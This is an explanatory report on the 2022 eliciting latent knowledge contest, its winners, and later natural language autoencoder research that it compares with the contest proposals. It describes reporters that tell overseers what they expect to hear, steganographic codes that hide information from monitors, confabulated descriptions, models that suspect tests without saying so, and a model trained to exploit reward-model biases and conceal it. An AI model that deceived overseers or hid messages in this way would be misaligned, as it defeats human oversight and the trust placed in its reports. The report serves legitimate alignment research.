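# What entrants in the 2022 eliciting latent knowledge contest did after the prizes were paid

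## What did the 2022 contest ask for, and who was paid?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to answer honestly about things it knows but its overseers cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem and gave it its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In January 2022, ARC opened a contest for proposed solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 (Alignment Research Center, *ELK prize results*, 2022). Nobody solved the problem, but ARC did not require a solution and paid for partial ideas worked out on paper.

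### The diamond in the vault

The 2021 paper explains the problem with a made-up example. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot operate it, so an AI system does. The core of that system is the predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People look at some of these forecasts and say which ones they like. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast that model scores highly.

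The search therefore selects for good footage, which can have more than one cause. The diamond may be on its pedestal, or a thief may have taken it and hung a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond on its pedestal. The owner sees the same video either way. The predictor can forecast the video correctly in the second case only if its computation somewhere includes the fact that the screen will go up, and this fact is the latent knowledge. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would still work once the AI system could fool any arrangement of sensors, so they proposed to question the predictor directly.

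The reporter is a second output attached to the same network. It answers plain questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using the predictor's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. The reporter also has to be trained, and people have to supply the correct answers. They can do that only in easy cases, such as when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough to see. The hope is that a reporter that answers truthfully in easy cases will also do so in hard ones.

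Two different reporters pass that training perfectly. The direct translator, which is the one ARC wants, answers from T(*s*), the predictor's internal state *s* translated into human terms. The human simulator answers from H(v(*s*)), the conclusions a person would draw from v(*s*), the footage and the actions alone. All the training labels come from people watching footage, so every label is a value of H(v(*s*)). The easy cases are easy because H(v(*s*)) and T(*s*) agree there, so both reporters make zero errors. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them. The two reporters give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and nobody has reliable labels for those cases.

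To argue about this in detail, the paper assumes that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. It can be used to calculate how probable unobserved things are, given the observed ones. A person's net might contain the variable "where is the diamond?", with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. Translation is simple in this example, because one can search the points for the diamond and see which of the person's values covers that spot. In general, though, the two nets could differ so much that nobody would know how to write down the translation. The paper calls this an ontology mismatch.

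### A builder against a breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation, called a counterexample, in which that strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder may object that the situation is inconsistent or that training would still find the honest reporter. If the objection fails, the builder must propose another strategy. The breaker only has to show that the situation is possible, not that it is likely. But the failure must be clear, meaning that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows the answer is wrong.

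The breaker wins the opening round with the human simulator. The builder then suggests that one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and afterwards label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that all is well, so a reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred. That reporter makes no mistakes in training but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

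So the builder has AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters bit by bit to reduce its error, may pick up some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than anything resembling science can. In that case the assistants could need much more computation than the vault's own AI system, and ARC wanted a solution that adds only a little to the computation used in training. As a last resort, the builder has people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people could not use it to label anything they care about.

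The authors concluded from these rounds that better data alone would not be enough, so they also wanted a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective that favors one reporter over another when both fit the data equally well. Most of the winning entries amount to proposals for such a term.

Rejecting an idea because of one conceivable failure is an odd standard. One reason for it was fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to find another. Another reason was speed, since working through simplified cases on paper is much faster than running experiments. In answers to readers under *ARC is hiring* (2022), a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, ARC wrote that it could rule out virtually every algorithm without running an experiment. It put the odds that its goal is achievable at "perhaps"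 50-50.

A strategy could fail the contest's standard and still help with real systems, which may not be as hostile as the ones the breaker invents. ARC had a counterexample for every family of strategies it paid for, so a prize did not mean that a strategy had met the standard.

### What ARC offered to pay for

In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder, who proposes strategies. It offered $5,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that a breaker would have to specify something new to defeat it. It offered $50,000 for a proposal ARC had not considered before that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Amounts in between were for promising ideas ARC already knew, new counterexamples, and entries that clarified the problem in some other way. Someone who submitted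 several proposals would get at least the prize for the best one, but perhaps not much more.

The existing counterexamples required entrants to allow for a translation between the two nets that was arbitrarily complicated and took arbitrarily much computation, while imitating a person took little. The predictor might compute what a person would believe about a question before it computed the true answer. Some tampering would look innocent at the time and leave nothing that a later experiment could find, and it might share no recognizable steps with the kind of tampering that people catch. Entrants could argue that any of these assumptions was impossible. ARC could also add counterexamples during the contest by posting them in the comments, and later entries had to deal with them.

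The same rules discouraged entrants from relying on clever data collection. ARC suspected that a solution would need a training objective that depends on the model's internal structure as well as its behavior, and it held purely behavioral proposals to a higher standard. This partly explains why so many of the winning entries are similar.

Finding a solution was only part of the contest's purpose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that a major aim was to support people while they learned enough about the problem to contribute, and that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it. It invited "dumb" questions and offered feedback on rough outlines. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, wrote that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. Karnofsky sat on ARC's board and published the post on January 5, in the week the contest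 opened, so he was well placed to know. ARC's *ARC is hiring!* (2022) fits his account. ARC then had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted one or two more. It asked above all for people excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK paper.

So a prize did not mean that ARC intended to develop the idea. Some of the money was closer to a stipend for learning how to work on ELK. It seems to have encouraged at least one recipient, who had been on LessWrong for about a month and wrote in the comments on that site's copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award made them want to try harder at ELK.

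### The retroactive prizes

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the contest, it paid four people for existing proposals: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, ARC restated ideas from Dalrymple, Kumar, Maxwell and Rohin Shah and tried to find a counterexample to each.

One idea was to hold out some sensors. The predictor would never have to forecast their readings, but the people labeling the data would see them and might notice tampering that the main camera missed. In response, the Alignment Research Center described an improved human simulator that predicts what every sensor will show, including the held-out ones, and reports what a person would conclude from all the readings. This simulator may not need much more computation than the original.

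Another idea was to detect hidden tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. If a small change to a sequence of actions turns a perfect deception into an obvious one, people can at least see that the sequence is suspicious. ARC responded by imagining an AI system that first installs a device on itself. The device stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of the system's next 50,000 actions and cuts power to the motors if the actions do not match. Any small change then results in no tampering at all, so there is no similar sequence with visible tampering to compare. ARC said it was claiming only that these failures were possible, and it doubted that the proposers had thought their ideas were immune to counterexamples. It tested the contest entries against possible counterexamples in the same way.

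### Who got the money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the entries in two batches. The first contained the 30 proposals, from 25 people, that arrived before January 14. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) announced $70,000 for eight people, but it lists only seven, with Jacob Hilton appearing twice. Sam Marks received $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri and "P", who asked to remain anonymous, received $10,000 each. Maria Shakhova received $5,000. Hilton received $10,000 for his own proposal and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. ARC would also have paid Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

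The second batch closed on February 15 and was far larger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not publish individual sums for this batch, only totals for the contest. Across both batches, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. The prizes came to $250,000, about $7,800 each on average, and the mentions to $24,000. Nobody received the top prize of $50,000, or more than the $20,000 that went to Marks. On ARC's scale, no entry was both new to ARC and either good enough or hard enough to break to earn the top prize.

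The $274,000 appears to cover both batches but probably not the retroactive prizes, since Kumar's $3,000 and Maxwell's $2,000 match neither size of award. If so, the first 30 proposals made up 15 percent of the entries but received about a quarter of the money. The early entrants may have been the best prepared, or later entrants may have had more counterexamples to get past. ARC also acknowledged that its standards had differed slightly between the first and second halves of the contest.

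ARC's final list arranges the winners by strategy:

| Strategy | Entries listed | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI system | 16 | Hoagy Cunningham; Gary Dunkerley; Gabor Fuisz; Curtis Huebner; Holden Karnofsky; Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar; Dmitrii Krasheninnikov; James Lucassen; John Maxwell; Edmund Mills; James Payor; Mary Phuong; Andreas Robinson; Stefan Schouten; Carl Shulman; Simon Skade |
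| Require the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world do not flip its answers | 1 | Sam Marks |
| Penalize a reporter for depending on too many parts of the predictor | 6 | Bryan Chen; Jacob Hilton; Holden Karnofsky; Thane Ruthenis; Maria Shakhova; Kevin Wang |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | 2 | Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer; "P" |
| Use the reporter to define causal interventions on the predictor | 1 | Abram Demski |
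| Train a sequence of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors | 3 | Derek Shiller; Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas; Oam Patel |

More than half of the listed entries belong to a single family. One public example, *ELK contest submission* (Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, 2022), describes a training setup in which the model can make forecasts only by asking the reporter questions, and explains why that might favor honesty. It then lists counterexamples to this proposal, with a possible repair for each. The published text is only a few paragraphs long.

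Most honorable mentions went to good versions of ideas that a familiar objection defeated. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters for giving varied answers, but a human simulator can do that by choosing at random among the possible worlds that fit the footage. Others proposed rewarding usefulness to a second AI system but had no defense against simple steganography, which hides information beneath a message's surface meaning. An entry that blocked the simple tricks, forcing ARC to think of subtler ones, received a prize instead.

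The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was pleased with the contest and surprised by the number and quality of the submissions. Several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that ARC had not seen, but most explored approaches that, at a high level, it had also considered. The proposals converged more than it had expected, with a few families of ideas covering about 90 percent of them. Outsiders have to take this assessment largely on trust, because only ARC had read all the entries and knew its own earlier thinking, though the prize amounts are consistent with it. ARC also warned against reading much into the absence of a prize. Many interesting ideas did not meet the formal condition, and ARC had made fuzzy judgment calls, some of them no doubt wrong, that it had no time to revisit.

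### Gaps in the published list

ARC gave 32 prizes, and its final list contains 32 people, counting "P", but the match is a coincidence. The list has 29 entries, three of them joint, and Karnofsky appears in two. It omits Viteri and Mandel, who both received money in the first round. ARC's discussion of the prize-winning ideas also includes a strategy in which the predictor uses a model of human reasoning as a subroutine, but it doesn't say who proposed it. Nothing in ARC's posts connects Viteri or Mandel to that strategy.

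Thirty-five people had some share in a prize, counting Viteri, Mandel, Dalrymple and Shavit, who were not on the list, and excluding Karnofsky, who was on it but could not accept the money. ARC did not name the recipients of the 24 honorable mentions. Some of them may have done more with the problem than the winners did, but outsiders would know only if the recipients disclosed their honorable mentions.

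The proposals are even harder to find, and most of the 197 never appeared in public. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *ELK First Round Contest Winners* asked where to read them, then noticed that ARC had promised to release summaries after the deadline. When ARC released the summaries, it said that it would not post all the submissions and encouraged people to publish their own. A few did. One entrant, who had just learned that they had won nothing, described their idea in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*. They suggested deliberately training one output of the network to be a human simulator, then penalizing the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation. *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?*, a pseudonymous post by someone with no experience in AI safety, includes a whole response and remarks on how the problem looked to an outsider.

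This makes some people much easier to follow than others. If a winner writes on public forums under their own name, an outsider can connect their entry to their later work. But an outsider can't distinguish a winner who took an idea into a company and never wrote about it from one who dropped the idea in March 2022. For many of the sixteen entries in the largest family, later work can be compared only with ARC's summary, in which ARC does not say who contributed which detail.

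### Descent and resemblance

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had thought of most of the approaches before the entries came in. Some were older still. ARC noted that earlier work by Taylor and others discusses an intuition similar to the one behind the continuity strategy. Because many people arrived at the same few ideas, a later paper's resemblance to a contest entry is poor evidence that the entry influenced it. Its writers may have read the entry, but they may equally have read the 2021 paper or an earlier source that the entry also drew on, or reached the idea independently.

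This report distinguishes descent from resemblance. Later work descends from a contest entry if it cites the entry, if the entrant develops the same idea further in it, or if its authors say the idea came from the entry. Work with a similar idea but none of these links only resembles the entry. For example, if a company publishes a method for training a reporter by how much its answers help a second model, and the paper never mentions the contest, that counts as resemblance, however closely the method matches an entry.

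An entrant's later work counts as a descendant of their entry only if it uses the entry's idea. An entrant who wins a prize for a regularizer and later publishes on a different way to find out what models know is still working on the problem, but not on the idea they submitted. Later work on an unrelated subject doesn't count either. The contest may still have influenced these careers, since it aimed to teach and recruit people, but they aren't evidence that anyone developed a submitted strategy further.

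In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple recalled that an earlier comment by Viteri had helped him to the idea behind his retroactive prize. He estimated that without it he would have been about half as likely to think of the idea. To work out Viteri's share, he used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each contributor the average of what they add over every order in which the contributors could arrive. Viteri adds nothing if he arrives first, because his comment alone wins no prize, and he adds half the prize if he arrives second. The average is a quarter, so Dalrymple suggested that ARC pass 25 percent of his prize to Viteri, and he believed that it did. By the test above, and on Dalrymple's own account, his proposal descends in part from Viteri's comment.

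## Did rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI become a research line?

Rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI did become a research line, but apparently not through the people who won prizes for the idea. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method whose training objective closely matches the most common proposal in the 2022 contest. Several groups have since tested and extended it. The paper does not mention the contest, and it credits the method to someone who was not among the winners. The entrants left a few forum posts and comment threads from 2022, in which they worked on one persistent objection.

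### Guessing the predictor's activations

Every proposal in this family adds a second AI system to the training setup and rewards the reporter when its answers help that system do its job. The Alignment Research Center wrote that in the most common form, the job is to guess the predictor's activations. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state *s* and answers a batch of questions about the vault. The second system receives the answers, but not *s*, and produces a guess *ŝ*. The reporter gets a larger reward the closer *ŝ* is to *s*, but its answers must still match people's labels in the easy cases.

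This scheme could reward honest reporting. When a thief hangs a screen in front of the camera, the predictor's activations encode the screen and the missing diamond. A direct translator reports both, which helps the second model guess *s*. A human simulator reports that the diamond is on its pedestal, which points the second model toward the wrong state. Its answers depend only on the footage and the actions, so they can't add any information about *s* beyond what those contain.

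Some entrants gave the second system other jobs, such as predicting future observations, tampering with sensors or defending them, but it had to be an AI system. The Alignment Research Center also considered rewarding answers that help a person predict future video, and found that this favors the wrong reporter, a human simulator. The simulator can first work out all the future video, then give the answers a person would reach after watching it. Those answers describe a world that works the way the person expects, so the person forecasts better with them than with the truth.

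### Answers that are useful and false

Steganography was a persistent objection to all of these proposals. If the reporter and the second model train together, they can develop a code that may have nothing to do with what the answers mean in English.

The Alignment Research Center described a simple version with two channels. The first is wording. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same thing, so the choice between them can carry one bit of information, and a long answer has room for many such choices. The second is any question that the reporter can answer and people can't. Nobody will catch a false answer to such a question, so the reporter can use yes and no as the ones and zeros of a message.

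Some invented numbers show how much a reporter could gain from the second channel. Take 100 yes/no questions that people can't answer, and allow only the words "yes" and "no", so that wording offers no hiding place. If the reporter may answer as it likes, the answers can carry 100 bits about the activations. Now suppose that it must tell the truth, that 90 percent of the true answers are "yes", and that the answers are independent of each other. Each one then carries

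−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

or about 47 bits for all 100. The dishonest reporter can send more than twice as much, and the training rewards it for doing so. Its advantage disappears only if the true answers are as unpredictable as coin flips.

The prize-winning proposals were meant to close both channels by removing variation in wording or asking questions with few possible answers, and by requiring the answers to be consistent. A reporter that answers at random will soon contradict itself, for example by saying that the diamond is in the vault and also in the thief's bag.

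ARC's harder counterexample is a reporter that never contradicts itself. It picks one of the worlds that a person would think possible given the footage and describes it faithfully, encoding its message in the choice of world. For instance, it can say whatever it likes about the dark side of the moon, because those details have no bearing on any other answer. Leaving out irrelevant questions fixes that example. But whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant details open, so the reporter can store data in its answers about those too, including its answer to the question that matters most to the overseer, whether anyone tampered.

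The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not claim that a real model could do this. Finding a suitable world might take far too much computation. ARC called the assumption that it was feasible an additional pessimistic one, and awarded these proposals prizes for that reason. Experiments could test whether training produces such codes, but in 2022 nobody in the discussion had run any.

### What the entrants did with the idea

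Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's submission, which Rohin Shah advised, moves the second model inside the predictor. One part of the network, the reporter, takes in the observations and answers questions about them. The other part forecasts the rest of the video and can learn about the observations only by asking the reporter. The designers would train the question-asking part by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, and the reporter also on questions that people had answered. If some forecasts require more understanding than people have, a reporter that acts as a human simulator loses information that the forecasts need, and the whole network does worse.

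The three entrants saw two ways around this. The network might develop a code, or the question-asking part might just ask "what was the input?" and do all the reasoning itself. They proposed penalizing long answers, high-entropy (hard-to-predict) answers, and questions or answers that don't look human. A reader doubted that steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text, had such a simple solution. The reply was that an entropy penalty would discourage arbitrary variation if coded answers have higher entropy than true ones, but would not handle steganography in general.

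The penalty removes most of the reward for lying but doesn't reward telling the truth. In the invented example, it can push the reporter from 100 bits down to 47, the amount that truthful answers would carry. But a reporter that says "yes" exactly 90 times out of 100 can still send 44 bits, none of which has to be true, because there are about 17 trillion ways to place the ten "no" answers.

Another entrant published an expanded version of a proposal in which the AI system takes notes for itself. As the system simulates its plans, training periodically forces it to write down its internal state in words and continue from those words alone. Before the system reads each note, another model rewords it without changing its meaning, which destroys any code that depends on wording. To counter codes hidden in the content, the entrant suggested training several systems separately and making each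 read the others' notes. The systems would all share ordinary English but would probably have developed different codes. The entrant thought the codes would eventually converge anyway, and expected the strongest remaining objection to be that such a complicated system would be hard to make perform well.

The longest argument was between Paul Christiano of ARC and "P", the anonymous winner. P won a prize for a way of compressing the predictor's state, but another of P's submissions had received an honorable mention. Christiano explained that ARC had categorized that submission as rewarding usefulness to another AI, and had been inconsistent about listing people twice. That category therefore had somewhat more than the 16 entries listed.

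P's proposal reverses the usual arrangement. Instead of letting a reporter write answers from which a second model guesses the activations, P would take questions that people have already answered correctly and train a generator to produce activations *z* that fit each question *Q* and answer *A*. To answer a new question, the system tries every possible answer and keeps the one with the largest value of

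P(*A* | *Q*) × P(*z* | *Q*, *A*),

which by Bayes' rule is the most probable answer given the activations. Steganography gets no foothold, because people wrote all the answers used in training. P expected the generator to be honest because honesty is simpler. Going straight from the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond takes less work than finding all the situations in which a person would say "diamond".

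Christiano first proposed a generator that models the scene as a person would and fills in the remaining activations at random. P replied that random activations would fit the data terribly. After several more messages, Christiano realized that he had been reading a different submission of P's. He agreed that the version P had in mind looked more promising than the ones that steganography defeats. But he worried that a single answer carries so little information about the activations that the generator might ignore it. He also sketched a new counterexample. People are always right in the training data, so the generator can rely on nobody having fooled them. If it then has to account for activations that show successful tampering, it might drop that assumption and stop relying on the supplied answer. In that case, "yes, the diamond is there" could fit the activations of a robbed vault well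 enough.

Christiano said this was not yet a formal description and that he would think about it more. P answered that the generator would gain nothing in training from such a rule, asked for pseudocode, and later marked the comment as no longer endorsed. The exchange ended there, without settling whether P's proposal works. It was the most technically detailed public discussion of the three.

It is unclear whether Scott Viteri's later work grew out of his contest entry. After the contest he worked on Markovian transformers, language models that must predict an answer from their own written reasoning without access to the original text. This also rewards text for being useful to a model that has no other input. But ARC never published his proposal, so its posts give no grounds for tracing the work to his entry, and the similarity alone doesn't establish a link.

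### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses data and one that restores it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose compressed form is English text. The target model is the language model that the researchers want to understand. As it reads a token (a word or part of a word), they record its activations at one layer as a vector *h*, a long list of numbers. A second model, the verbalizer, receives *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. A third, the reconstructor, receives only *z* and estimates *h*.

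Both helpers start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being read. The verbalizer's prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the researchers insert *h* where one of the prompt's tokens would go. The two train together to minimize

L = E ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²,

the average squared distance between the real vector and the reconstruction R(*z*), after scaling every *h* to length one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the error. Put in the terms of 2022, a reporter describes a predictor's internal state, and it earns more when a second model can guess the activations from the description.

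The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/E‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h̄* is the average activation vector. Always guessing *h̄* scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders scored about 0.3–0.4 at the start of reinforcement learning and 0.6–0.8 at the end. Even the best descriptions left about a fifth of the variance unexplained, which could include something an overseer would want to know.

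Nothing in L requires *z* to be true, or even readable. Readability comes mostly from a warm start before the reinforcement learning. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. During reinforcement learning they also applied a KL penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from a reference model's. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a later replication, used the verbalizer from the start of the run as the reference.

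The warm start brings back a version of the human simulator. Claude writes its lists from the text without seeing the activations, so they are guesses about what the target model is thinking. A verbalizer that has learned to imitate them may recover the gist of the text from *h* and then write what an outsider would guess. Reinforcement learning should discourage this wherever the guesses describe *h* poorly, as the entrants of 2022 had hoped. But the verbalizer is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could add inferences that the activation does not contain.

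The researchers did find evidence that the descriptions capture something the target model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. When the added vector was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

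### The old objections in real models

Early runs without the warm start gave ARC's worry some support. In some of them, the text degenerated into gibberish while the variance explained kept rising. The two models had found a code that the reconstructor could use but a person could not read, which shows that the objective alone does not favor English. This is cruder than the steganography ARC described, because anyone can see that gibberish is not an honest report.

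Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for subtler codes in the finished autoencoders. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. If the wording carried a hidden message, these changes should have made the reconstruction much worse. The scores fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The note-taking entrant had wanted to rewrite notes during training to prevent codes, while Anthropic's researchers rewrote the descriptions afterwards to check whether any had formed. They still think the method would probably lead to steganography with enough training.

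However, paraphrasing only tests whether information is hidden in the wording. If the verbalizer stores information in false statements, those statements survive translation into French, and verbalizers make many false statements, which the researchers call confabulation. For example, a verbalizer given a text about Korean dynastic records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Verbalizers got general themes right more often than names and quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighboring tokens was more likely to be true.

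Deleting claims one at a time showed which ones the reconstructor relied on. Removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text hurt it more than removing an unrelated one. Some false claims therefore carry information, though not necessarily through a code like ARC's. A claim that names the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor identify the dynasty, and a loss that measures only distance does little to penalize the mistake.

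Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's other worry was that the second part of the network would just ask for the input. The verbalizers did something similar, sometimes copying sentences from the text instead of describing anything. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions repeated runs of 11.2 tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that saw only those last 12 tokens, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Much of what looks like successful description could therefore be quotation, although this verbalizer's scores on most of their other tests hardly changed.

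### Catching a model that suspects a test

Anthropic developed the method to audit its own models, and one use is to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response, generated a description at each one, and had another model grade the descriptions. They flagged a response if at least one description clearly referred to a test. More than 5 percent of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

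Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the rates: 16 percent in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1 percent in real conversations on Claude.ai.

No one can check these figures directly, because nobody knows what the model believed. The researchers instead changed things that should affect the belief. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried. Pushing the activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested raised or lowered it, respectively, on all six evaluations. The measure therefore tends to move as expected, but its absolute level means little, because flagging a response on any one of 50 descriptions is an arbitrary rule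 that can magnify a small error rate. The measure can also miss suspicion that the model voices openly, as it did in one test, apparently because few of the 50 sampled tokens fell in the relevant passage.

For the auditing experiment, researchers trained the target model themselves, so they knew what an audit should find. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent built on another Claude model had to discover that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in the scoring. Anthropic reported that the agent succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an autoencoder but without access to the target's training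 data. Without an autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model.

This is the closest Anthropic's paper comes to the 2022 problem, since the target conceals information when asked but that information can be recovered from its activations. The experiment is imperfect evidence of such recovery, though. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it could have drawn on traces of the fictitious study in its own weights as well as on the activations. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. And when the agent could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it found them almost at once and the autoencoder gave no benefit.

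### Tests against known answers

Since the summer of 2026, other researchers have tested more directly whether the descriptions are true. The most favorable result comes from Bazzani and Mossing, who are not fully independent, since Mossing works at Anthropic and helped write the original paper, and Bazzani did the work in an Anthropic fellowship. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and chose three facts that help predict text but that a chatbot has little practice stating: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. They asked Qwen for each fact in 32 phrasings, giving it either the text or descriptions of its activations while reading the text. With almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions.

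So the method can recover things a model has worked out but can't report when asked. Humans could check these things, since the researchers knew all the answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, had similar success with models trained to keep a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version, verbalized the difference, and recovered the word from most of the models.

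Bazzani and Mossing found that every score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and about how the model had solved a math problem. The 2022 proposals relied on the assumption that whatever helps the second model will also help the person reading the answers, which held here early in training but not later.

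*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger conflict. In autoencoders for three open models, an index of confabulation rose with the variance explained, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Anthropic's researchers had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their autoencoders, so the effect may depend on the model or the measure of confabulation. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The paper does not establish whether better reconstruction must increase confabulation.

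Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains why descriptions that allow good reconstruction can still contain false claims. Training requires a description to identify its own activation, but not to rule out a false account of it. Using one released autoencoder, Denamganaï had the reconstructor compare each description with descriptions of other activations, and the matching description won all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with one claim changed to a false one, the original won only 60.2 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing given a sample size of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points.

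The second test treats the verbalizer's own description as the true account, but such descriptions often contain errors, so some of the comparisons may have been between two false accounts. Still, the reconstructor could compare both accounts with the real activation, which a human overseer could not do. Rewriting by an unrelated model barely affected the descriptions, so Denamganaï also found no sign of a private code. The weakness was in the descriptions' content, which paraphrasing can't fix. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same point philosophically, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly.

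Researchers have tried several fixes. Bazzani and Mossing had another model reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but mostly by becoming vague. Doing it only briefly at the end improved accuracy with much less vagueness. This works only for claims that someone can check against the text, so it is another case of training on easy examples and hoping that honesty carries over. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbalizer. The note-taking entrant made separately trained systems read each other's notes for a similar reason, since a system that hasn't learned a code can't use it.

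### Resemblance without descent

Natural language autoencoders do not meet the contest's standard, and their inventors at Anthropic never said they would. The researchers built a tool for present models, not for a predictor that understands the world far better than people do, and they recommended confirming its findings by other means. Each description also covers only one vector, whereas a reporter was supposed to answer any question about the predictor's whole view of the world. But the reward and the main worry about it are the same as in 2022.

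The published record does not show that the 2026 method came from the contest entries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that Kit Fraser-Taliente invented it while he was in Anthropic's fellowship program. They credit early conversations with, and writing by, seven people, none of whom is on ARC's list of winners for this strategy. Two of the seven, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, had independently proposed a similar design in 2023 under the name Consistency Lens, and Roger advised the project in its early stages. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method while the Anthropic team was working on theirs. Since several people found the idea separately, it could have appeared in 2026 without a contest entry.

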